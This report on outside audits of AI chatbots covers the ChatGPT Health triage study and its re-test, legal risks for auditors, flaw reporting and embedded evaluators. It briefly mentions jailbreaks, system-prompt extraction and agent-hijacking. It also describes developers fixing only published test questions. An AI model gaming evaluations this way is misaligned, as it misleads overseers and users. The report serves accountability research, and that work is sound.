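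The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* breaks these down by condition. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. All five ketoacidosis misses came from the version with laboratory results. Without those results, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency room in all 16 answers. Most of the five wrong answers named the condition but cited details such as normal potassium or the patient's ability to sip water as reassuring.

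Four of the five misses involved a Black patient. If five misses fell at random across the 16 variants, a split at least that uneven between Black and white patients would happen about 28% of the time. Across all clear cases that needed care at level C or D, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The uncertainty range for that gap is about −8 to +14 percentage points, so the audit neither found racial bias nor ruled it out.

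The *Nature Medicine* reviewers noticed how few emergencies the study included, and one questioned whether four vignettes could support its main claim, according to the *Peer Review File*. On January 27, the researchers responded by testing ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery). It got all 128 answers right. The reviewer then observed that the product seemed to do better across all the emergencies than the paper had presented. The paper reports the new result, but its abstract still leads with the 52%.

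Pooling the six conditions gives 33 misses in 192 answers, or 17%, but that isn't the true rate either. The researchers ran the extra cases more than two weeks later, possibly on a different version of the model, and the pooled rate depends on which conditions they chose. It would have been 0% if they had tested only strokes and 88% if they had tested only this asthma attack.

Running 16 variants of each vignette adds little information about the failure rate, because answers about the same patient tend to agree. Counting conditions is more realistic. If asthma counts as one failure and the other five conditions as passes, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from under 1% to 64%, and even that assumes the six conditions were a random sample of emergencies.

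Pooling also weakens the study's broader claim that ChatGPT Health does worst "at clinical extremes". In the main test, it was right on 93% of clear cases at level B and 77% at level C, but only 35% at A and 48% at D. Including the textbook emergencies raises accuracy at D to 83%, higher than at C. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the model tends towards the middle of the scale. But in 22 of 32 answers, it sent a patient with Bell's palsy, a usually temporary weakness of the face, to the emergency room (level D) when the gold label was C.

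### Too much care for minor problems

ChatGPT Health recommended more urgent care than necessary in 83 of its 128 answers (64.8%) about patients who could safely stay at home. It sent none of them to the emergency room and mostly advised an ordinary doctor's appointment.

Most of these errors came from vignettes without measurements. ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95% of those, compared with 34% of vignettes with measurements. For a sore throat, all 16 answers recommended staying at home when the message included a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection. When the message gave only symptoms, 13 of 16 answers recommended a doctor's visit, often to check for strep.

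The researchers removed the test result but kept the gold label at A. A doctor who hadn't seen the negative result might well want the test done. The 64.8% therefore partly measures caution about missing information, and how much of that caution is excessive depends on how much an unnecessary appointment burdens the patient.

### A friend's remark

Some variants included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious," and others included a false alarm. Such remarks can cause *anchoring*, in which people give too much weight to an early suggestion.

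In edge cases, ChatGPT Health's recommendation differed from its answer to the plain version of the vignette in 32 of 240 answers with a remark and 8 of 240 without one. Using a statistical model that compares answers about the same vignette, the researchers estimated that the odds of a shift were 11.7 times higher with a remark (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Calculated directly from the totals, the odds are about 4.5 times higher.

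Either way, the remarks probably had an effect, but the paper's abstract makes it sound more dangerous than it was. The abstract describes friends and family playing symptoms down, and most of the shifts going towards less urgent care, though only 21 of the 40 did. The main analysis also combined reassuring remarks with false alarms. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians accepted. In clear cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged slightly fewer patients when there was a remark (15 of 112) than when there wasn't (20 of 112).

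### The suicide-crisis banner

ChatGPT can display a "Help is available" banner with a link to 988, the US suicide and crisis line. In one vignette, a patient describes suicidal thoughts and has a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 variants when the message gave only symptoms, but in none when it also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on whether someone in that state needs a crisis line.

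A reviewer asked whether this would hold in other cases, so the researchers added five scenarios, for a total of seven scenarios and 224 answers. The banner appeared in 41 of those answers. Ten of the 14 vignettes did not trigger it in any variant.

The evidence is weak for the press release's claim that the banner was "inverted relative to clinical risk", meaning that it appeared more reliably for people in less danger. In the supplement's grouping, the banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers to patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method, 23 of 96 answers to those with active thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 answers to the patient with passive thoughts, such as wishing not to wake up. All 23 banners in the second group came from one scenario. The researchers told the reviewers that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and clinical severity.

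The banner's inconsistency is much better established. In 12 of the 14 vignettes it appeared either every time or never, so chance variation between runs can't explain much of the pattern. Without the banner, the written reply could still urge the patient to see someone soon, but a person in crisis may need the phone number at once.

### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI's spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argues that people use ChatGPT Health in conversations, where they can answer follow-up questions and add details, while the researchers required an assessment after one message.

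The reviewers had raised a similar concern. One thought the prompts were unlike anything a patient would write, and suggested that the researchers let the product answer freely and then sort its answers into the four levels themselves. The researchers kept the letter format, defended it as reproducible, and listed it as a limitation. They had not tried any other wording of the prompt.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was, if anything, too easy, because the vignettes were complete and well organised, while real patients leave out details. They cite a randomised study in which members of the public under-reported their symptoms and misapplied correct advice. They reason that a product that fails with good information is unlikely to do better when the information is poor.

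That argument is plausible but incomplete. Real patients give worse information at first than the test messages do, which makes triage harder, but they can also answer questions, which makes it easier. A test of single messages can't show which effect is larger.

### The Macquarie re-test and its change of mind

In March 2026, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera of Macquarie University in Sydney published the first version of *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, which tested the effect of the format directly. They put 17 of their own scenarios to five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through the API. Each scenario had two versions worded as a patient might write them, and each model answered each version five times in the Mount Sinai format and five times in free text. Two LLM judges then converted the free-text answers into letters.

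Accuracy was 63.6% in the Mount Sinai format and 70.1% in free text. The difference was far larger in a separate experiment on an asthma case. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency room in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it answered in free text. Gemini 3.1 Pro's emergency room recommendations rose from 0 to 25. The researchers concluded that forcing the models to choose a letter was the dominant cause of failure, and that the format could "manufacture apparent failure".

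Some of their own results already conflicted with their conclusion. Two Claude models recommended emergency care in all 25 answers under both formats. Several models became less likely to recommend the emergency room when the team removed the format instructions from the Mount Sinai prompts. The first version's abstract also states that every model handled ketoacidosis correctly in every trial, which was true only of the team's own scenarios. On the original symptoms-only ketoacidosis prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the emergency room in all 8 variants without a friend's remark but in only 1 of the 8 with one. Anchoring may therefore be more dangerous in other models than the Mount Sinai audit found it to be in ChatGPT Health.

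A later version of the paper adds a more careful experiment. The researchers ran the plain variant of all 60 Mount Sinai vignettes, with no remark or obstacle, twice on six models. They also rewrote the vignettes as patients' messages with the same facts, and a doctor checked the rewrites. This let them change the wording and the answer format separately.

This time, free text did slightly worse. Accuracy was 81.8% with the original prompts, 78.7% with patient-style messages and free-text answers, and 84.4% with the same messages and answers restricted to a letter. The researchers now say that their earlier claim, that natural interaction improves triage accuracy, does not hold in general, and they have narrowed the paper's title and conclusions.

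They offer three reasons for the reversal. Some of the patient-style messages in the first experiment left out measurements. That experiment also changed the system prompt and the answer format together, so it could not separate their effects. Finally, judges had to convert free text into a letter, which introduces errors. The first version described the 17 scenarios as written by researchers, but according to the later one, language models generated them under a physician's direction.

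The table shows how often each system recommended the emergency room for the four disputed vignettes. ChatGPT Health's column covers all 16 variants, while the other columns cover two runs of the plain variant on each of six models. The table gives both counts where the two judges disagreed about the free-text answers.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original format | Six models, original format | Six models, patient wording, free text | Six models, patient wording, forced letter |
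|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with lab results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| **Under-triage rate** | **52%** | **17%** | **50%** | **21%** |

The free-text rate almost exactly matches the Mount Sinai headline figure, but the misses have a different pattern. ChatGPT Health never missed ketoacidosis described only by its symptoms, which was one of the main sources of misses in free text.

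### When "be seen today" counts as a miss

In free text, the models typically responded to the symptoms-only ketoacidosis message by telling the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or they couldn't check. For the symptoms-only asthma attack, they usually recommended being seen within hours at an urgent care clinic or an emergency room.

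None of the four levels fits this advice, because "today" is sooner than C's 24–48 hours but less urgent than D's "now". The judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they chose C, which counted as a miss. All the free-text misses on these four vignettes were Cs. When a model had to answer with a single letter, it couldn't give a plan, and it chose D every time for symptoms-only ketoacidosis.

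A keyword search of 720 free-text answers suggested that 60% gave advice that depended on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a question. The Mount Sinai researchers had instructed ChatGPT Health in their prompt not to wait for this missing information, and the Macquarie experiment never supplied it.

A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers agreed with the judges' rating of C for two of the disputed ones and considered both safe. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is only one doctor's opinion of two answers. The safety of conditional advice also depends on whether the patient can follow it. Someone with a blood sugar meter can act on "go if it's above 250", but a frightened patient may remember only "get seen today" and book a late-afternoon appointment.

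Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the measured rate depends heavily on the format, varying between 17% and 50%. They also write that the clinical content of the advice stayed the same, but their design can't show that, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. They collected new answers for each format instead of rescoring the same ones, so a model may have given different advice when it had to choose a letter.

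### Is the asthma attack an emergency?

The asthma label matters more to the headline than any other choice in the study. Ramaswamy and colleagues base the label on guidelines under which the patient's measurements are signs of approaching respiratory failure. The patient's peak flow, a measure of how fast they can breathe out, is 62% of their best. Their oxygen is slightly low and their carbon dioxide slightly high, which suggests they aren't moving enough air. The researchers write that no experienced clinician would delay treatment.

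The doctor who reviewed the Macquarie answers disagreed. The patient can still speak in full sentences, and according to the re-test, D may not be the only defensible level. The case for D is weaker still in the symptoms-only version, which keeps the D label but removes the peak flow, oxygen and carbon dioxide readings that justify it. The published accounts of the vignette also differ on whether the inhaler helped, with a table in the paper describing no relief and the supplement describing partial relief.

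One doctor's opinion doesn't overturn a label that three others agreed on, but those three worked from the same guidelines and were testing the product together. Their high kappa therefore shows only that they applied the standard consistently, and doctors outside the team might apply it differently. On 15 disputed cases that the Macquarie doctor reviewed a second time, the doctor's own choice fell within the Mount Sinai range in fewer than half. The Macquarie team deliberately picked hard cases, so disagreement across all 60 vignettes is probably lower.

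Relabelling a few scenarios would greatly change the headline figure. If the asthma attack were labelled an edge case, with C and D both acceptable, ketoacidosis would be the only emergency left in the main test, and the under-triage rate would be 5 in 32, or 16%. Including the four textbook emergencies would lower it to 3%.

Stricter labels would have raised the rate of missed emergencies. The physicians accepted either C or D for 12 scenarios, including suspected appendicitis and bleeding in the upper gut, and ChatGPT Health chose C about 73% of the time. If they had required D for all 12, the rate in the main test would have been about 70%. The weakest point in the 51.6% figure is that the labels allow a suspected appendicitis to wait a day but not this asthma attack.

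### What survives the dispute

The Mount Sinai researchers tested ChatGPT Health, the product that patients use. The Macquarie team used the API instead, because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia at the time, and the API's answers can differ from the consumer product's. The re-test also used different models, most of them larger than the version of GPT-5-mini that ChatGPT Health was running on.

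OpenAI's hidden instructions to ChatGPT Health could also greatly affect its answers. In a single trial, the Macquarie team told GPT-5.3 Instant to reason like an experienced clinician and choose one of four levels. The model got 90% of the patient-style messages right, compared with about 74% in free text without the instruction. Outsiders don't know what instructions ChatGPT Health received in January, so they can't tell from the re-test how it would have answered in free text.

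The re-test suggests that the letter format was not the whole problem. On the asthma vignette with measurements, all six models chose the emergency room every time in the original format, while ChatGPT Health chose it in 3 of 16 variants. The six models saw only the plain variant, so the comparison isn't exact. ChatGPT Health missed 1 of the 4 disputed vignettes in their plain variants, but that is too few answers to compare with the models' 17%. Still, race, sex, remarks and obstacles made little difference to its under-triage overall, so ChatGPT Health probably did handle the asthma case worse than the other models.

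The five ketoacidosis misses are the clearest individual failures. The re-test does not dispute that a patient with those laboratory results belongs in an emergency room, and all six other models recommended emergency care under every format. ChatGPT Health had the results and named the condition in its explanation, but still recommended waiting a day or two. The format required it to pick one letter, and the choices included D, the emergency option.

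The banner finding also still stands, because the banner is part of the product and a test through the API could not have reproduced or refuted it. OpenAI may have changed the banner since January, so the finding may not describe how it behaves today.

The evidence does not support 51.6% as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, or the general claim that it fails at both ends of the scale. It also does not support the claim in the re-test's original title that format, not capability, causes the failures. The researchers who made that claim have withdrawn it.

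Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the re-test. Mount Sinai said in February that the team would test updated versions of ChatGPT Health, but no repeat of the triage audit seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The Duke researchers who got access to the product in August compared its answers with standard ChatGPT's but did not judge whether the answers were correct.

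Later studies of other chatbots give only indirect evidence. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 answers to high-risk questions about breathing problems, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The scoring allowed acceptable alternatives to the main label, but the Mount Sinai test's scoring of its asthma case did not.

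Forced labels are also still in use. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) required every chatbot to choose a level from A to D and state its confidence. The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and stated high confidence each time, so a patient could not have used the stated confidence to spot the mistake.

### What a scripted conversation would settle

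Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for a test in which the chatbot can ask questions and the patient's answers are fixed in advance. They consider this the most important experiment missing from the field, including their own work.

For each vignette, the researchers would write a sheet of facts that the patient knows but doesn't mention at first. The sheet for ketoacidosis might give a blood sugar reading, a ketone reading and the time of the last insulin dose. A tester would send the opening message, use the sheet to answer the chatbot's questions, and say "I don't know" to anything the sheet didn't cover. Doctors would score the chatbot's final advice and note whether it had asked for the fact that decided the case.

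*SIM-UT* (2026), a test of medical chatbots for low- and middle-income countries, already uses long conversations, with more than 5,000 turns in several languages. Its simulated users can be more varied and lifelike than a script, but they may volunteer a crucial fact to one chatbot and not to another. With a script, every chatbot can get the same facts by asking for them, so a difference in the results is easier to trace to the chatbot.

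Testers could check OpenAI's objection by running scripted conversations with ChatGPT Health itself. If the product asks for the blood sugar reading and then sends the patient to hospital, "get seen today" was a reasonable first reply, and a single-message test should not have counted it as a miss. The objection fails if the product never asks, or if it gets the reading and still advises waiting. Testers could also end half of the conversations by asking for a single-letter answer, to see whether the format still changes the result once the product has the facts.

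The test would need many more conditions but could use fewer variants of each. If ChatGPT Health handled 60 different emergencies without a miss, the upper limit on its failure rate for emergencies of that kind would be about 5%. Running each emergency three times, with about four messages per conversation, would take about 720 messages, fewer than the 960 the Mount Sinai team sent in three days.

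A script can't settle whether the asthma attack is an emergency. The researchers would need a larger panel of doctors from outside the team and a triage scale with a level for "today". A script also can't show whether patients give accurate answers or follow the advice. Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician who directs a diagnosis research centre at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the real test of such products is how they perform when actual patients use them for triage. That would mean following people who asked ChatGPT Health for advice to find out what happened to them, but only OpenAI knows who they are.

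## What may outside researchers test, and do companies fix what they report?

Outside researchers may ask a chatbot most things that a customer may ask, but companies' terms often restrict using scripts to ask questions in bulk. Neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have a law that protects AI auditors in general, and companies' own promises of protection mostly cover security research. The best evidence that companies fix published faults comes from a 2018 audit of face-analysis software, and there is little such evidence for language models.

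### Terms of service and account bans

An uninvited researcher usually needs an account to test a chatbot in depth, which requires accepting the company's terms of service. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, warn that these terms may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Read broadly, a ban on reverse engineering could cover getting a chatbot to reveal its system prompt, which auditors sometimes do to build a copy of a product. A ban on automatic data collection could cover almost any script that sends questions and saves the answers.

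The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that the company can also restrict the researcher's account. A ban is a nuisance to a researcher who asks single questions from new accounts. It does more damage to a test of the memory function, because the researcher may have spent months building up a history and can't move it to another account.

Typing prompts by hand avoids the rules on automation but limits the size of the test. Five people at Mount Sinai took three days to enter 960 prompts into ChatGPT Health. At that pace, they would take about three months to run the 30,000 trials needed to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000.

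### The law in the United States and Europe

The main American law on computer misuse is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization and also lets companies sue. Researchers long feared that breaking a website's terms might count as unauthorized access. Christian Sandvig, first author on *Auditing Algorithms*, challenged the law in court with colleagues who wanted to use invented accounts to test job sites for discrimination. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a site's terms isn't by itself a crime under the act. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*.

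In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne, warns that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Security researchers look for ways an attacker could break into a system or steal data, so the policy may not protect someone who measures how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council also wanted the law to explicitly protect tests for bias, discrimination and harmful output. The policy guides only prosecutors, so a company could still sue a researcher.

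Copyright law matters less for most chatbot audits. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software, but security researchers have an exemption. In 2024 the US Copyright Office advised against a similar exemption for research on bias and other harms of AI. It reasoned that the obstacles researchers described came mostly from companies' terms and account controls, which Section 1201 doesn't govern.

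An auditor who opens an ordinary account and types in questions therefore seems unlikely to be prosecuted in the United States. The auditor is more likely to lose the account or face a claim for breach of contract. The legal risk is less clear for someone who bypasses bot detection or uses prompts designed to defeat a safeguard.

The EU's AI Act provides for outside checks of some high-risk systems. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes how notified bodies, which are organisations appointed by member states, can examine a system's documents and test it before it goes on sale. These checks don't help a university team that tests a chatbot uninvited. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to a safe harbor. Companies that sign it promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators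 to whom they give access, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. But the promise concerns "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons, so it probably wouldn't cover a study of bad legal citations.

### What the companies promise

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Some protection existed for security research. For example, in a 2024 version of its program on the reporting platform Bugcrowd, OpenAI promised a safe harbor for vulnerability research done within its guidelines.

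Rules written for security research are a poor fit for audits. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic's policy allows only the actions "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability exists. One successful break-in is enough to prove a security hole, but an auditor measuring whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% or 20% of cases has to keep testing long after the first failure. The policy may not protect that further testing.

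The policies also affect when researchers can publish. Anthropic supports their right to disclose vulnerabilities but asks them to coordinate the timing. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days and asks reporters not to publicize the details while it works on a fix. Waiting makes sense if attackers could exploit the flaw, but when a chatbot is telling people with a dangerous illness to stay at home, the main effect of waiting is that its users aren't warned.

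In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) started a bounty program that pays outsiders for reporting safety problems that aren't security holes. It covers, for example, attacks that hijack an AI agent at least half the time. It excludes "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". ChatGPT Health's missing crisis banner might qualify, because the banner is a separate component that engineers can repair. A tendency to underestimate the urgency of asthma cases is less likely to qualify, because nobody may know which change would fix it. Ways of bypassing controls on automation also count as reportable flaws, so a researcher who uses one to run a large audit could look like an attacker.

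HackerOne (2026) announced a broader safe harbor for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorized good-faith research, and to support the researcher if someone else does. Adoption is voluntary, and CyberScoop noted that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of their own research programs.

A promise not to sue does little for a researcher whose account has been suspended, so Brundage and colleagues want safe harbors to cover suspensions as well as lawsuits. The protection would apply only to researchers who disclose flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. They add that companies could do most of this by contract, without waiting for legislation.

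It is hard to say how much research the present rules prevent, because studies that a university's lawyers stop at the planning stage leave no published record. At the Stanford workshop, Geiger said real examples of deterred research would help the case for legal protection, which suggests that advocates had few. Many of the audits described so far did go ahead without an invitation.

### What a flaw report contains

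*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes three proposals modelled on software security. Researchers would submit standard flaw reports and follow agreed rules of engagement. Companies would run disclosure programs that cover many kinds of flaw and legally protect the people who report them. A central body would pass each report to every company affected, since a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards often works on other models.

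A standard report identifies the system, gives the time of the test, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. It also names the policy that the flaw violates. When the flaw concerns a model's answers, Longpre and Appel recommend stating how often the bad answer appears. The ketoacidosis result from the Mount Sinai audit of ChatGPT Health would look roughly like this:

| Field | Entry |
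|---|---|
| System and route | ChatGPT Health, through the ChatGPT website, new conversation each time |
| Date | January 9–11, 2026 |
| What happened | Given laboratory results showing diabetic ketoacidosis, it advised care within 24–48 hours |
| Standard violated | Clinical guidelines, under which three physicians required the emergency room now |
| How to reproduce | The full text of 16 prompts, including the instruction to answer with one letter |
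| How often | 5 of 16 answers with the laboratory results, 0 of 16 without them |
| Possible harm | A patient delays urgent treatment |
| Other systems | Six other models chose the emergency room in all 12 answers to the plain prompt |
| Already public? | Yes, since February 23, 2026 |

OpenAI's engineers could start work from this report, whereas one that said only "ChatGPT misses emergencies" would give them little to go on. OpenAI might object to the instruction to answer with one letter, which is visible in the report. The frequency is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 56% if the 16 answers were independent, and all 16 concern the same invented patient.

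The "other systems" entry helps researchers decide who should receive the report. This flaw seems specific to ChatGPT Health, so the report should go to OpenAI. In the Macquarie re-test, Claude Opus 4.6 usually stopped recommending the emergency room for ketoacidosis once the message included a friend's remark. A report on that should go to Anthropic. Other makers of health chatbots would also have reason to read it, since remarks also affected ChatGPT Health's advice in borderline cases.

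### What has come of the proposals

The standard report has progressed furthest. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a free online form that produces one and can send it to several organisations at once. The researchers first compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms ranged from 7 fields (OpenAI's on Bugcrowd) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI). Only three let people report anonymously. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the fault occurred on the website or through the API, but of these details, most forms asked only for the model's name.

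The FLARE-AI form has six required fields and up to about 30 in all. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities, since even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the reporter can download the report or choose who receives it, including AI developers, security agencies and public databases of AI incidents.

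Several organisations have promised to connect their systems to the FLARE-AI reporting form, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop. That is progress, but Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. FLARE-AI passes reports on and keeps no copy, so the reporter still has to chase the company for an answer. The central body proposed in 2025 would also decide how long a flaw should stay confidential and deal with companies that want more time, which FLARE-AI does not do.

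Legal protection for researchers has advanced less. HackerOne's safe harbor and OpenAI's safety bounty each adopt part of the proposal. But the safe harbor binds only companies that choose to adopt it, and for most faults in ordinary advice, OpenAI decides whether the bounty applies.

### Evaluators by invitation

A few evaluators now have access that uninvited auditors cannot get. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR publishes its own conclusions and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can, however,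 require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it lists which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

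*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier METR review, was done under worse terms, which let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report. An evaluator with deeper access can learn more but also sees more that the company wants to keep secret, so readers may have to trust conclusions they can't check.

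OpenAI followed in November with narrower terms. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will study OpenAI's largest training run of one kind and can set its own priorities within it.

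Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but may not request them simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

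In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this was far less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo may talk to employees only if OpenAI approves them in advance or joins the discussion. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

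Neither arrangement appears to cover consumer applications so far. OpenAI's first assessments concern models during training and internal use, and METR's published work at Anthropic concerns risks from the models and from AI speeding up research. These may well be the larger dangers, but nobody embedded at either company seems to be checking what a health chatbot tells someone with chest pain. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI could find out which model and hidden instructions ChatGPT Health uses and how often its users describe emergencies, which outsiders have been unable to establish.

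Invited evaluators can also negotiate legal protection. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests writing a safe harbor into each agreement, so that evaluators don't soften their conclusions for fear of a lawsuit. The safe harbor would protect only work within the agreed scope, and it wouldn't cover uninvited auditors, because they have no such agreement.

### What happened after Gender Shades

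The best-known evidence that companies fix problems after researchers publish them is now mostly historical. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. The test used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Each company's software misclassified between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

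Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, about six months after the first audit's publication, and described the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
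| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies improved greatly, and all three did better than Kairos and Amazon, which the first audit had left out. The publicity probably helped, but the comparison can't show how much, because there are no 2017 figures for Kairos and Amazon. Those two might also have been improving, from an even worse start. The named companies might also have released better versions without the publicity.

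IBM's case shows why someone outside the company should do the second test. Soon after the first audit, IBM announced that a new version had cut its errors nearly tenfold on its own set of similar photographs, which would have put the error rate for darker-skinned women at about 3.5%. Raji and Buolamwini measured a rate of 17.0% in the second test. Differences in the photographs or settings may explain part of the gap, but a customer who relied on the announcement would have expected far fewer mistakes than they found.

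The follow-up used the same photographs as the first audit, so it couldn't fully distinguish general improvement from improvement on those photographs alone. This is a modest concern for software with a single narrow task but a larger one for a chatbot, because a developer can add an instruction or filter that corrects the answers to the published questions and little else.

### Have audits repaired language models?

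Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, write that well-publicized audits have "occasionally" changed deployed models. They cite the 2019 face-analysis follow-up study for this. Nobody seems to have published a similar study of chatbots, comparing companies named in an audit with companies that weren't.

Several repeated measurements show change. The BBC's second round found fewer significant problems in news answers than its first. GPT-3.5 favoured white names on résumés, and none of the later models tested by Gao and colleagues did so significantly. Some of those later models favoured Black names, however, so removing one bias may have introduced another. It is hard to tell whether the audits caused the improvements, because developers were replacing their models throughout the period and every company could read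 about every audit, which left no unaffected group for comparison.

A product can also change for the worse, as Grok 4's web version did during an audit. Without a public record of what a company changed and why, outsiders can't tell a repair from an unrelated update.

Companies have mostly responded to the audits described so far by disputing their methods. After one such dispute, Thomson Reuters gave the Stanford researchers access to its Westlaw tool, but giving access doesn't correct the tool's answers. A company can have a fair objection to an audit and still need to fix the problems it found.

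There is also little public evidence on how often developers fix only the published test questions, since few auditors have repeated a test with both old and new ones. Suppose a chatbot fails 30 of 100 published questions and 30 of 100 similar ones that the auditor has kept back. A year later it fails 5 of the published questions and 28 of the others. The failure rate has fallen by 25 points on the published questions but by only 2 on those the developer had never seen, and a drop of 2 could easily be chance. The 23-point gap between the two sets, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 33, would be strong evidence that the developer had mainly fixed the published questions.

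An auditor could run this kind of test on ChatGPT's crisis banner, which disappeared in one of the Mount Sinai vignettes when normal blood results were added. A developer could make the banner appear for that exact message in an afternoon. To check whether the fix works for other messages, the auditor would replace the blood results with another irrelevant detail, such as a normal chest X-ray, and describe the patient's distress in new words.

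## Who pays for audits, and how does that affect what they find?

Whoever pays for an audit usually picks the auditor, decides what to test and controls who sees the result. When the audited company pays, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. The strongest evidence that this matters comes from a field experiment in India, where pollution auditors reported far more honestly once factories could no longer choose or pay them and someone re-checked their readings. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on AI audits, but New York City's required audits of hiring software have several of the same weaknesses.

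An audit is *mandated* if a law or regulator requires it, and *market-driven* if the demand comes instead from buyers, insurers, competitors, investors or readers. The audited company may pay in either case.

### Six kinds of payer

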